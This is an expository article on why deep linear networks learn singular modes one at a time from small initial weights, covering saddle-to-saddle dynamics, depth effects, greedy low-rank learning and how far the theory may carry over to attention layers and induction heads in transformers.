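# Stage-wise learning in deep linear networks and its extension to transformers

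## What are deep linear networks and attention layers, and what does it mean to learn in stages?

A deep linear network is a neural network that only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. A product of matrices is a matrix, so the network can compute only what a single matrix could. Researchers study it because of how it trains. When its weights start small, it learns the target map one piece at a time, and its error stays almost flat for long stretches and then falls suddenly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, sometimes train in a similar way, and a growing number of researchers are studying how much of the mathematics of deep linear networks also applies to transformers.

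### Layers, loss and gradient descent

An ordinary network layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes each entry of the result through a fixed function φ, the activation function. Its output is φ(Wx + b). A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, obtain the deep linear network from this definition by setting φ(z) = z. Without biases, and with L weight matrices, the network computes

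f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ x.

A network is trained to reduce a loss, which measures its error. The squared loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the desired output, summed over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number η, called the learning rate. As η goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dW/dt = −∂(loss)/∂W. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of finite steps. Real transformers differ from this setting in training as well as architecture, because they take finite steps on random batches of data, usually with an optimizer that rescales each weight's step.

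### Splitting a matrix into modes

The pieces that a deep linear network learns come from the singular value decomposition, a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) changes the direction and length of most inputs, but it keeps two perpendicular inputs on their original lines. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which has the same length but points the opposite way. Every input is a weighted sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so these two results determine M.

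Every matrix can be described this way. It sends perpendicular input directions v to perpendicular output directions u, stretching each by a factor s that is never negative. These factors are the singular values, which are 3 and 1 for M. An input direction, its output direction and their singular value make up a singular mode. If u and v have length one, the matrix is the sum of s·u·vᵀ over its modes. For M, the strong mode contributes a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the weak mode contributes one with rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

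Suppose a network has learned only the strong mode. Given the input (1, 0), it returns (1.5, 1.5), where M would return (1, 2). The two outputs have the correct sum, but they are equal when they should differ by 1. Midway through training, a deep linear network is in a similar state, having learned some modes but not others.

The matrix to decompose is the input-output correlation of the training data, which is the sum over all training examples of the desired output times the transposed input. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, observed that when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, learning depends on the data only through this matrix.

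### Why a linear map can be awkward to learn

When each layer of a two-layer linear network is a single number, the network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. If the target is to multiply by s, the loss is ½(s − ab)², where the ½ only simplifies the gradient.

As a function of the product ab, this loss is a parabola, so it is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with one lowest point and nowhere else for descent to get stuck. But gradient descent changes a and b separately, and the loss has a different shape as a function of both. When s = 1, for example, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½. A convex function cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so the loss is not convex in a and b, even though the map from input to output is linear.

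One step of gradient descent increases a by η·b·(s − ab) and b by η·a·(s − ab). Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight, so at (0, 0) both changes are zero and training would stay there. This point is not a minimum, because increasing a and b together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction is called a saddle point.

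Small starting weights put the network right beside this saddle. Start from a = b = 0.01, with s = 1 and η = 0.1. Both weights at first grow by about 10 per cent a step, which is quick, but 10 per cent of very little hardly changes the product. The loss goes like this:

| Step | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.496 |
| 40 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.002 |

The flat stretch at the start of the loss curve is called a plateau, and a sudden drop follows it. The same process produces both: the weights grow throughout, but the loss barely changes until their product is large enough to reduce it noticeably.

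Larger networks have the same kind of landscape. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that the squared loss of a deep linear network of any depth and width is non-convex, but that every local minimum is global and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. Training therefore has no suboptimal local minima to get stuck in, though it may slow down near saddles.

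With several modes to learn, the plateau and the drop can repeat. Learning in stages means this alternation of long plateaus and rapid improvement. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes training paths that start near zero and run along almost flat parts of the landscape, with a sharp drop each time the network learns another singular value, the largest first. When training starts far from zero, the network learns all the singular values at once, and faster, so the staging depends on the starting point as well as the architecture. The repeated pattern is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains that it can arise when training passes close to one saddle after another.

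### Attention

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. The transformer's attention layers carry information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and gave the form of attention described below.

Three trained matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the key's length (its number of entries). The results are scores. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

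weight on token m = exp(score of m) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j).

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs H such computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer combines their outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer.

A trained deep linear network applies the same matrix to every input. A trained attention layer also has fixed weight matrices, but the proportions in which it mixes tokens depend on the sequence, which is what "context-dependent computation" means. For example, if a query scores 2 against one token and 0 against another, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Replacing the second token with one that also scores 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.50, even though neither the first token nor the query has changed.

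Softmax is hard to handle mathematically, so theorists often remove it and use the scores directly, which gives linear attention. Collect the tokens as the columns of a matrix X, and write Vᵢ, Kᵢ and Qᵢ for the value, key and query matrices of head i. With N the context length, meaning the number of examples in the sequence, the layer computes

X + (1/N) · Σᵢ Vᵢ X Xᵀ Kᵢᵀ Qᵢ X,

where the sum runs over the H heads. The name is a little misleading. X appears three times in each term of the sum, so doubling every token multiplies the sum by eight, where a linear map would only double it. As Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, stress, linear attention is still a nonlinear function of its input. It does lose something. The weight on a token still depends on the query, but the tokens no longer compete for a fixed total, so the swap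 in the example above would leave the first token's weight where it was.

The key and query matrices enter the formula only through the product Kᵢᵀ Qᵢ. Many theoretical papers, including *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023), therefore replace this product with a single trained matrix, called merged key-query weights. Real transformers keep the two matrices separate. Both versions can compute the same functions if the separate matrices are large enough or there are enough heads, but they may train very differently, for the same reason that a product ab trains differently from a single number.

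### A task that needs the context

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The standard test case for theory is in-context linear regression, which goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). Each sequence has its own hidden vector w. The sequence contains some inputs x with their outputs y = w·x, and ends with a query input whose output the model must predict.

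Here is one such sequence with two-dimensional inputs (D = 2) and three examples (N = 3). The hidden rule is w = (2, −1).

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, first entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x, second entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 (placeholder) |

The correct answer is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. In the next sequence the rule might be w = (−1, 1), and the correct answer to the same query would be −2. No fixed map from query to answer can be right for both sequences, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

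Transformers can learn to do this. Garg and colleagues trained one with 9.5 million parameters on 20-dimensional inputs. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear rule, reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorizing the rules used in training can't plausibly explain this, because even the best match among those 32 million rules would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new sequence.

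In 2025, Zhang and colleagues analysed a version for linear attention in which the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. Each eigenvalue λ of Λ is the variance of the inputs along one principal direction. The loss is the squared error on the query's output.

### Abrupt learning in transformers

Much of the interest in how attention trains goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed transformer language models of many sizes through training and found a short window in which they became much better at using context. The paper measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed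 there for the rest of the run. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

Induction heads formed in the same window. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The induction head then compares the current token, A, with this copied information. It finds a match at the earlier B, which now carries the information that A came before it, and copies B to the output. Standard one-layer transformers cannot do this, and in the experiments they showed neither the heads nor the bump. In large models the evidence is mainly correlational,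 so it is harder to establish how much of the improvement the heads cause.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a query image, which matched one of the two. The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, its accuracy rose sharply to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues, including Saxe, who helped to solve the linear case in 2013, suggested that the plateau may indicate a saddle point. The idea is appealing because presumably neither head in the circuit is much use without the other, just as increasing a does not reduce the loss while b is zero.

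Such plateaus do not seem to require softmax. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found one in a one-layer transformer with linear attention, trained to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. During the plateau, the attention weights gradually shifted towards the right tokens while the loss barely moved, much as a and b grew with little effect on the loss in the two-weight example. Their network also contained a nonlinear layer, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of a shared cause. They wrote that a unifying account of such plateaus was still missing.

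A theory built for products of matrices might help explain how induction heads form, because an attention head multiplies its value, key and query weights together, and a product of weights that start small changes slowly at first. But Zhang and colleagues' solvable model of linear attention has a single layer and is trained on a regression task. An induction head in an ordinary transformer needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models trained on text.

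## Why does a deep linear network learn one singular mode at a time?

The two-weight network of the previous section had one plateau because it had one number to learn. A network with two weight matrices may have hundreds of modes to learn, and each weight can affect all of them. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues showed why the network still learns the modes separately. For suitable data and starting weights, the equations for the matrices split into separate copies of the two-weight equations, one per singular mode. The singular value s of each mode sets how fast the network learns it.

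### From matrices to modes

Take a network that computes W₂W₁x, and let the loss be half the squared error, summed over the training examples. Gradient flow then gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (C − W₂W₁G)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁G) W₁ᵀ.

Here C is the input-output correlation from the previous section, and G is the input correlation, the sum of x·xᵀ over the examples. The time constant τ is one divided by the learning rate, so t is measured in passes through the training set. The bracketed term is the remaining error, and each matrix changes in proportion to this error times the other matrix, just as a and b did.

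We first simplify by assuming whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, scaled so that G is the identity matrix. Practitioners often preprocess data this way. The bracket then becomes C − W₂W₁, so training only has to make W₂W₁ equal to C.

The second step is a change of coordinates. Mode α of C has an input direction v_α, an output direction u_α and a singular value s_α. Let a_α = W₁v_α, which is the hidden activity that the input v_α produces, and let b_α = W₂ᵀu_α, which lists how strongly each hidden unit drives the output direction u_α. Both are vectors with one entry per hidden unit. When the input is v_α, the output along u_β is the dot product a_α·b_β. Training should bring this to s_α when α and β are the same mode, and to zero otherwise. In these coordinates the equations read

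τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ (a_α·b_γ) b_γ

τ db_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) a_α − Σ (a_γ·b_α) a_γ,

where the sums run over all the other modes γ.

Saxe and colleagues describe the first term as cooperation and the second as competition. The first term turns a_α and b_α towards each other and lengthens both until their dot product reaches s_α. The second acts whenever modes overlap. For example, if two modes run through the same hidden unit, the input of one also excites the output of the other. The second term reduces this error by moving the two modes onto different combinations of hidden units. If there are fewer hidden units than modes, training ends with only the strongest modes, as many as there are hidden units.

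Competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so the 2013 analysis begins from a special one. Give each mode its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to the directions of all the others, and let a_α and b_α both point along it. Every dot product between different modes is then zero. The competition terms vanish, and the remaining terms only lengthen or shorten vectors without turning them, so the modes stay separate for the rest of training. Weight settings of this kind form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves. Only the two lengths of each mode change. If a and b now stand for these lengths, they obey

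τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

This is gradient flow for the two-weight network of the previous section.

### Solving for one mode

The difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Its rate of change is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt), and both terms equal 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so they cancel. This is due to a symmetry in the loss, which doesn't change when a is doubled and b is halved because their product stays the same. Noether's theorem, from physics, links each continuous symmetry of this sort to a conserved quantity.

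Weights that start small therefore end up nearly equal. Suppose that s = 1 and that a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01. Then a² − b² is 0.0003, and it must still be 0.0003 when ab reaches 1. At that point a is about 1.00008 and b about 0.99993, so they differ by only 0.015 per cent, although a started twice as large as b. Assuming that a = b from the start therefore changes little.

Now let u = ab be the strength of the mode. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ, and when a = b the sum a² + b² is just 2u. So

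du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of a population that grows until it fills its habitat. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and as u approaches s the growth dies away. From a starting strength u₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve (a sigmoid)

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)).

Setting u = s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

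t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

The singular value appears twice in this formula, but a logarithm changes slowly, so doubling s roughly halves the time.

For example, three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1, each starting at u₀ = 0.0001, have the following times in units of τ.

| Singular value | 10 per cent learned | Half learned | 90 per cent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
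| 2 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 4.61 | 5.70 |

Each mode reaches 90 per cent of its final value before the next reaches 10 per cent. The loss starts at 10.5 and falls in three steps, levelling off near 2.5 and again near 0.5. All three modes grow from the beginning, but they grow exponentially at different rates, so their sizes soon differ widely. When the strongest mode reaches half its final value, at u = 2, the second is only 0.02 and the third 0.0014.

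Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. With u₀ = 10⁻⁸, the half-learning times rise to 2.5, 4.8 and 9.2, while the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes the same time as before. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that as the starting strength goes to zero, so does the climb's share of the total training time.

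The same paper compares this network with one that has a single weight matrix, where each mode obeys τ du/dt = s − u, with no factor of u in front. Starting from zero, every mode is half learned after 0.69τ, whatever its singular value, and there is no plateau. The two networks can compute the same maps, so the plateaus and the ordering must both come from multiplying two trained matrices.

### The formula against simulated networks

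A decoupled start requires already knowing the singular modes, which are what the network is supposed to learn. In practice, it matters whether the formula also describes networks that start from small random weights, where the modes compete.

Saxe and colleagues tested this on 32 input patterns at right angles to one another, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. They generated the features from a binary tree with five levels. They compared the formula with two simulated networks, each with 32 hidden units. One was linear, and the other used the activation function tanh, which squashes each hidden unit's activity to between −1 and 1. A tanh network has no single product matrix to decompose, so they measured the strength of the correlation between its inputs and its current outputs along each of the data's singular modes. They plotted seven modes, from the strongest down to the 31st.

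The formula approximated the learning curves of both networks reasonably well, but the simulated networks learned later than predicted. The paper measures this delay over 100 random initializations as the difference between the simulated and predicted times to half-learning, divided by the predicted time. It attributes the delay to competition between modes, which the formula leaves out, and in the tanh network also to the tanh nonlinearity.

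The agreement with the tanh network is weaker evidence than it may seem, because tanh(z) is almost equal to z for small z, so a tanh network with small weights is nearly linear at first. Saxe and colleagues thought the resemblance probably depended on the task, and they did not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network was well into its nonlinear range. The linear network's agreement is more informative because its random initial weights violated the decoupling assumption. The agreement holds anyway because small random weights line up with the data's modes early in training, as the next section explains.

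### Why broad distinctions come before fine ones

The tree structure in that test came from research on how children learn concepts. Infants and young children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones. Rogers and McClelland had found the same order in a simulated nonlinear network that learned the properties of living things. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Saxe and colleagues set out in 2018 to derive this order from the mode equations.

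The items in their smallest example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Every item has its own input unit, which makes the inputs white. If the data are written as a table of ones and zeros, the singular values are √7 (about 2.65), √3 (about 1.73), 1 and 1. The strongest mode represents what all four items share, and the next contrasts animals with plants. Of the last two, one contrasts the canary with the salmon and the other contrasts the oak with the rose.

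The contrast between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items, while the contrast between canary and salmon involves only two. To show that this is general, the 2018 paper analyses features that descend a tree. Each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 and passes down to the items at the tips, with a small chance of flipping at every branch. Items that share a recent ancestor therefore agree on most features. In such data the singular modes match the branchings of the tree, and the singular values shrink from top to bottom. If every branch splits in the same way, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with the level's depth.

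Learning modes in this order also produces temporary mistakes. In the four-item example, the network's answer to "can it fly?" develops like this, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| plus animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| plus canary versus salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

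The value for the salmon rises to 0.5 before it falls back to zero, although no training example showed a flying salmon. Gradient flow never increases the total error, but it can increase the error on a single entry if that reduces the error on the others. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from direct experience. This never happens in a network with a single weight matrix, because each prediction moves steadily towards its final value.

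The match with children is qualitative, and one well-known finding seems to go against it. People learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", more quickly than "animal" or "robin". In laboratory experiments with artificial categories, they often learn the middle level first even when the experimenters control how frequently each item appears. In the theory, a network trained on the simple tree always learns the broadest distinction first. Saxe and colleagues respond that the naming studies involve older children, and that the order depends on singular values, which are largest for the middle level if its categories differ enough from one another. The network then learns that level first. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory compatible with either order. Testing the theory properly would require measuring the statistics that children encounter.

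### What the result depends on

The derivation assumes a squared loss, which is why the data enter only through C and G. With the losses used to train language models, the error is no longer a linear function of the network's output, so these two matrices are not enough. The derivation also assumes a learning rate small enough that even the fastest mode takes many passes through the data to learn.

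The dynamics can also be solved from other starting weights, so the decoupled start matters less than it might seem. In 1998, Fukumizu found a solution for starting weights whose two layers are balanced, meaning that the sum of a_α·a_αᵀ over the modes equals the sum of b_α·b_αᵀ. This solution allows the modes to overlap. Saxe and colleagues note that their own solution gives more insight into how long each mode takes to learn, and that it extends to deeper networks. Small random weights also roughly satisfy the balance condition. According to Wendin and Altafini, a start near zero keeps the singular values of the different layers almost identical throughout training. Large starting weights can violate both the decoupling and balance conditions, and a later section covers them.

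Real data most obviously violate the assumption of white inputs. Pixels and words are correlated, and some input directions vary far more than others. The mode equations survive if the principal directions of the inputs coincide with the input directions v of the modes, so that one change of coordinates makes both C and G diagonal. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, go through this case step by step. If δ is the input variance along v, the strength of the mode obeys

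du/dt = 2u(s − δu)/τ,

and ends at s/δ. They conclude that the input variance changes where a mode ends up but not the time course. That is nearly right. The early growth rate is still 2s/τ, but a mode with a lower ceiling reaches it sooner. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.0001, raising δ from 1 to 10 shortens the time to half-learning from 4.6τ to 3.5τ.

The input variance δ also affects s itself. If the true map stretches the direction v by a factor m, then s = mδ. A direction with m = 1 and variance 4 has s = 4, so the network learns it before a direction with m = 2 and variance 1, which has s = 2. The network may therefore learn a direction first simply because the input varies most along it.

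Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used equations of this form to predict when a nonlinear network acquires new skills. Their task had five skills, each of which was to tell whether three particular bits out of 32 contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra input bits indicated which skill to apply. Some skills came up more often than others, and this frequency corresponds to δ in the model. All the skills reach the same final strength, but the more frequent ones reach it sooner. The researchers fitted the model's one adjustable constant to a network trained on a single skill. The model then predicted when all five skills emerged in a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, and they report an equivalent result for a transformer. The fitted constant slows the model down by a factor of 22, because the network has to construct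 each skill from raw bits, while the model is given the skills ready-made. The model's success is therefore in predicting the relative timing of the skills and the shape of their learning curves.

To see whether real inputs line up with the task in this way, Saxe and colleagues checked MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The input correlation was approximately diagonal in the coordinates of the task's modes. This is encouraging, but MNIST is a simple dataset, so the result may not hold for more complex data.

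When the directions do not line up, the equations generally cannot be solved exactly. Jarvis and colleagues show that the equations keep a similar form, with an extra matrix that relates the two sets of directions, but the modes no longer separate. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) handles directions that almost line up by treating the mismatch as a small perturbation of the solvable case.

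*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) gives the clearest account of a large mismatch. It studies a two-layer linear network with a single output and inputs that have equal variance in every direction except one. In one simulation, that direction had 21 times the variance of the others, and the correct rule pointed about 73 degrees away from it. But the input-output correlation pointed only about 9 degrees away from it, because the large variance dominates the correlation.

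Training had two phases. After a plateau, the weights grew along the direction of the correlation, following the same sigmoid as in the white case. They then turned sharply towards the correct rule. The loss fell smoothly in this second phase, without another plateau, because the weights in both layers were already large and changes in one took effect at once. Watanabe and colleagues found that the second phase disappears when the correct rule lies exactly along the exceptional direction or at right angles to it. In those cases a single change of coordinates again makes both correlations diagonal, and one sigmoid describes all of training.

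## Why does training stall near saddle points, and which one comes next?

In the previous section, the loss of the network with singular values 4, 2 and 1 started at 10.5 and levelled off near 2.5 and then 0.5. The network has a saddle point at each of these three losses. Training from small weights does not pass near its four other saddles. To explain stage-wise learning, we therefore have to explain both how long training stays near a saddle and what determines which saddle comes next.

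### The saddles of a two-layer network

In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero only if ab = s or a = b = 0, so at these points the mode is either fully learned or missing. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik showed that something similar holds for larger two-layer linear networks. If the inputs are white and the singular values differ, the gradient vanishes only where the network computes some of the modes exactly and the rest not at all. Each choice of modes gives a family of weight settings, because multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

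Three modes allow eight choices. The loss at each is half the sum of the squared singular values that are missing:

| Singular values learned | Loss | Three hidden units | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5 | saddle | saddle |
| 1 | 10 | saddle | saddle |
| 2 | 8.5 | saddle | saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | saddle | saddle |
| 4 | 2.5 | saddle | saddle |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | saddle | saddle |
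| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | saddle | minimum |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 0 | minimum | out of reach |

The only minimum is the best fit the hidden layer allows. Saxe and colleagues count "r choose n" families that use every hidden unit, where r is the number of modes and n is the number of hidden units. This gives three families for the last column. Only the family with the strongest modes is stable.

When a hidden unit is unused, the loss can fall because that unit can start learning a missing mode. At the saddle with 4 and 1 in the last column, both units are in use, but the loss can still fall if the unit carrying the weakest mode gradually turns towards the middle mode. Halfway through the turn, at 45 degrees, the unit captures a strength of 1.5, and the loss has fallen from 2 to 1.375.

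Kawaguchi's theorem, described earlier, rules out bad local minima at any depth, but deeper networks have flatter saddles. In a two-layer network, the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle, which makes the saddle "strict". With more layers, a saddle may have no such direction. If all L weights of a mode equal a, the loss is ½(s − a^L)², which is about ½s² − s·a^L when a is small. For s = 1 and a = 0.01, the loss is about 0.0001 below its value at the saddle (a = 0) when L = 2, but only about 0.00000001 below it when L = 4.

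### How long an escape takes

Training slows down near a strict saddle because the gradient is small there, but it almost never ends at one. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proved for a symmetric version of the two-layer network that gradient flow from random weights has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle.

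The length of the wait follows from the equation for a single mode. Let all L weights start at a₀, and measure time in units of τ. While the weights are small, the remaining error is about s, so

da/dt = s·a^(L−1).

With two matrices this is da/dt = s·a. The weights grow exponentially and reach a size of order one after a time of about ln(1/a₀)/s. With more matrices, a^(−(L−2)) falls at the constant rate (L − 2)s. It starts at a₀^(−(L−2)), so it reaches zero, where a becomes infinite, at time

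t = a₀^(−(L−2)) / ((L − 2)s).

The approximation breaks down shortly before then, but the wait is already over. For s = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, the wait is 4.6 when L = 2, 100 when L = 3 and 5,000 when L = 4. Making the weights ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to the wait when L = 2, but multiplies it by 10 when L = 3 and by 100 when L = 4.

These waits apply only if the weights start in a helpful direction. If a two-weight network starts at a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, it moves straight into the saddle and stays there. If b is −0.0099 instead, the sum a + b starts at 0.0001 and grows at rate s, so the network escapes after about twice the usual wait.

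### The cost of depth

The figures above make deep networks look almost untrainable, whereas Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that learning time can level off as depth increases. The two results hold different things fixed. The waits of 4.6, 100 and 5,000 compare networks whose individual weights start at the same size. Saxe and colleagues compared networks in which each mode starts at the same overall strength u₀, which is the product of its L weights. For a deep network to have the same u₀, its individual weights must be larger:

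| L | Wait if every weight starts at 0.01 | Starting weight for u₀ = 0.0001 | Wait from that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.046 | 22 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁵ | 0.40 | 198 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁹⁴ | 0.91 | 85 |

The last column eventually falls because the strength obeys τ du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − u), where the factor L appears because all L weights change at once. In practice this speedup disappears because deep networks need a smaller learning rate to remain stable. Saxe and colleagues estimate that the best rate shrinks as 1/L. The number of training steps is then proportional to L times the wait, and levels off as L grows at a value proportional to 1/(u₀s).

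They tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits, using linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices). Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and the modes started decoupled with strength 0.001. For each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that learned fastest. As predicted, learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rates fell roughly as 1/L.

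Learning time levels off as depth increases, but with u₀ = 0.0001 the ceiling is about a thousand times the two-layer figure. Depth adds little learning time only if the modes start with strengths near one, and ordinary random weights do not ensure this. When Saxe and colleagues scaled random weights so that each layer preserves the length of a typical vector, learning time grew with depth. Multiplying many such matrices together makes most singular values of the product tiny, so most modes start with almost no strength. Random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, gave learning times that did not depend on depth.

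Depth also affects how cleanly the stages separate. For example, two modes might have singular values 2 and 1 and starting weights of 0.01. When the stronger mode escapes, the weaker mode's weights have grown to about 0.1 in a two-layer network, but only to 0.02 in a three-layer network. With three layers, a mode grows slowly until just before it escapes, so the weaker one is still near its starting value.

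In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) proved how small the starting weights must be for incremental learning, in which one mode is nearly learned before the next has made much progress. When two modes are close in strength, a two-layer network needs exponentially small starting weights, while a network with three or more layers needs only polynomially small ones. For example, if the singular values are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger mode must be 90 per cent learned before the weaker is 10 per cent learned, solving their equations shows that the weights must start below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ with two layers, but only below about 0.045 with three. A two-layer network with ordinary starting weights is therefore unlikely to learn similar modes in clean steps.

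### Greedy low-rank learning

When the inputs are white, the next saddle always adds the strongest missing mode. According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* showed that a two-layer network learns its singular values strictly one at a time as the starting weights go to zero.

Many problems do not split into fixed modes. In matrix completion, for instance, the training data are a few entries of an unknown matrix, and the network has to fill in the rest. Changing the estimate of one entry can change which direction is best to learn next. Li and colleagues describe what training does here as an algorithm, which they call greedy low-rank learning. In terms of a two-layer network, it works like this:

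1. Start with no hidden units, so that the product matrix is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix, and find the single mode along which the loss falls fastest.
3. Add one hidden unit with tiny weights along that mode.
4. Train all the hidden units, old and new, until the gradient with respect to the weights is zero.
5. If no added unit could lower the loss, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

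The number of hidden units in use is the rank of the product matrix, so the algorithm looks for a good fit of rank one, then rank two, and so on. For white inputs, step 2 always picks the strongest mode not yet learned. Step 4 does not change the earlier modes in that case, but in matrix completion it may change everything learned so far.

This behavior is easiest to explain near zero, where the gradient with respect to the product of the weight matrices is almost constant and each component of the weights grows exponentially at a rate set by that gradient. The fastest-growing component soon becomes much larger than the others, just as repeated multiplication by a matrix turns almost any vector towards the matrix's leading eigenvector. The weights then behave like those of a network with one hidden unit until they approach the next saddle.

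This account settled a question about which solution gradient descent reaches when many fit the data. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, from very small weights, it reaches the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a four-by-four matrix completion problem in which one solution has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, and another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the rank-one solution because it fits the data perfectly at rank one and so never uses a second hidden unit.

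Their proof fully covers the first phase, provided that the fastest-growing direction is unique. For later phases, they must also assume that training arrives at each saddle with a large enough component along the best escape direction. In simulations on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three, with 30 per cent of its entries visible, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

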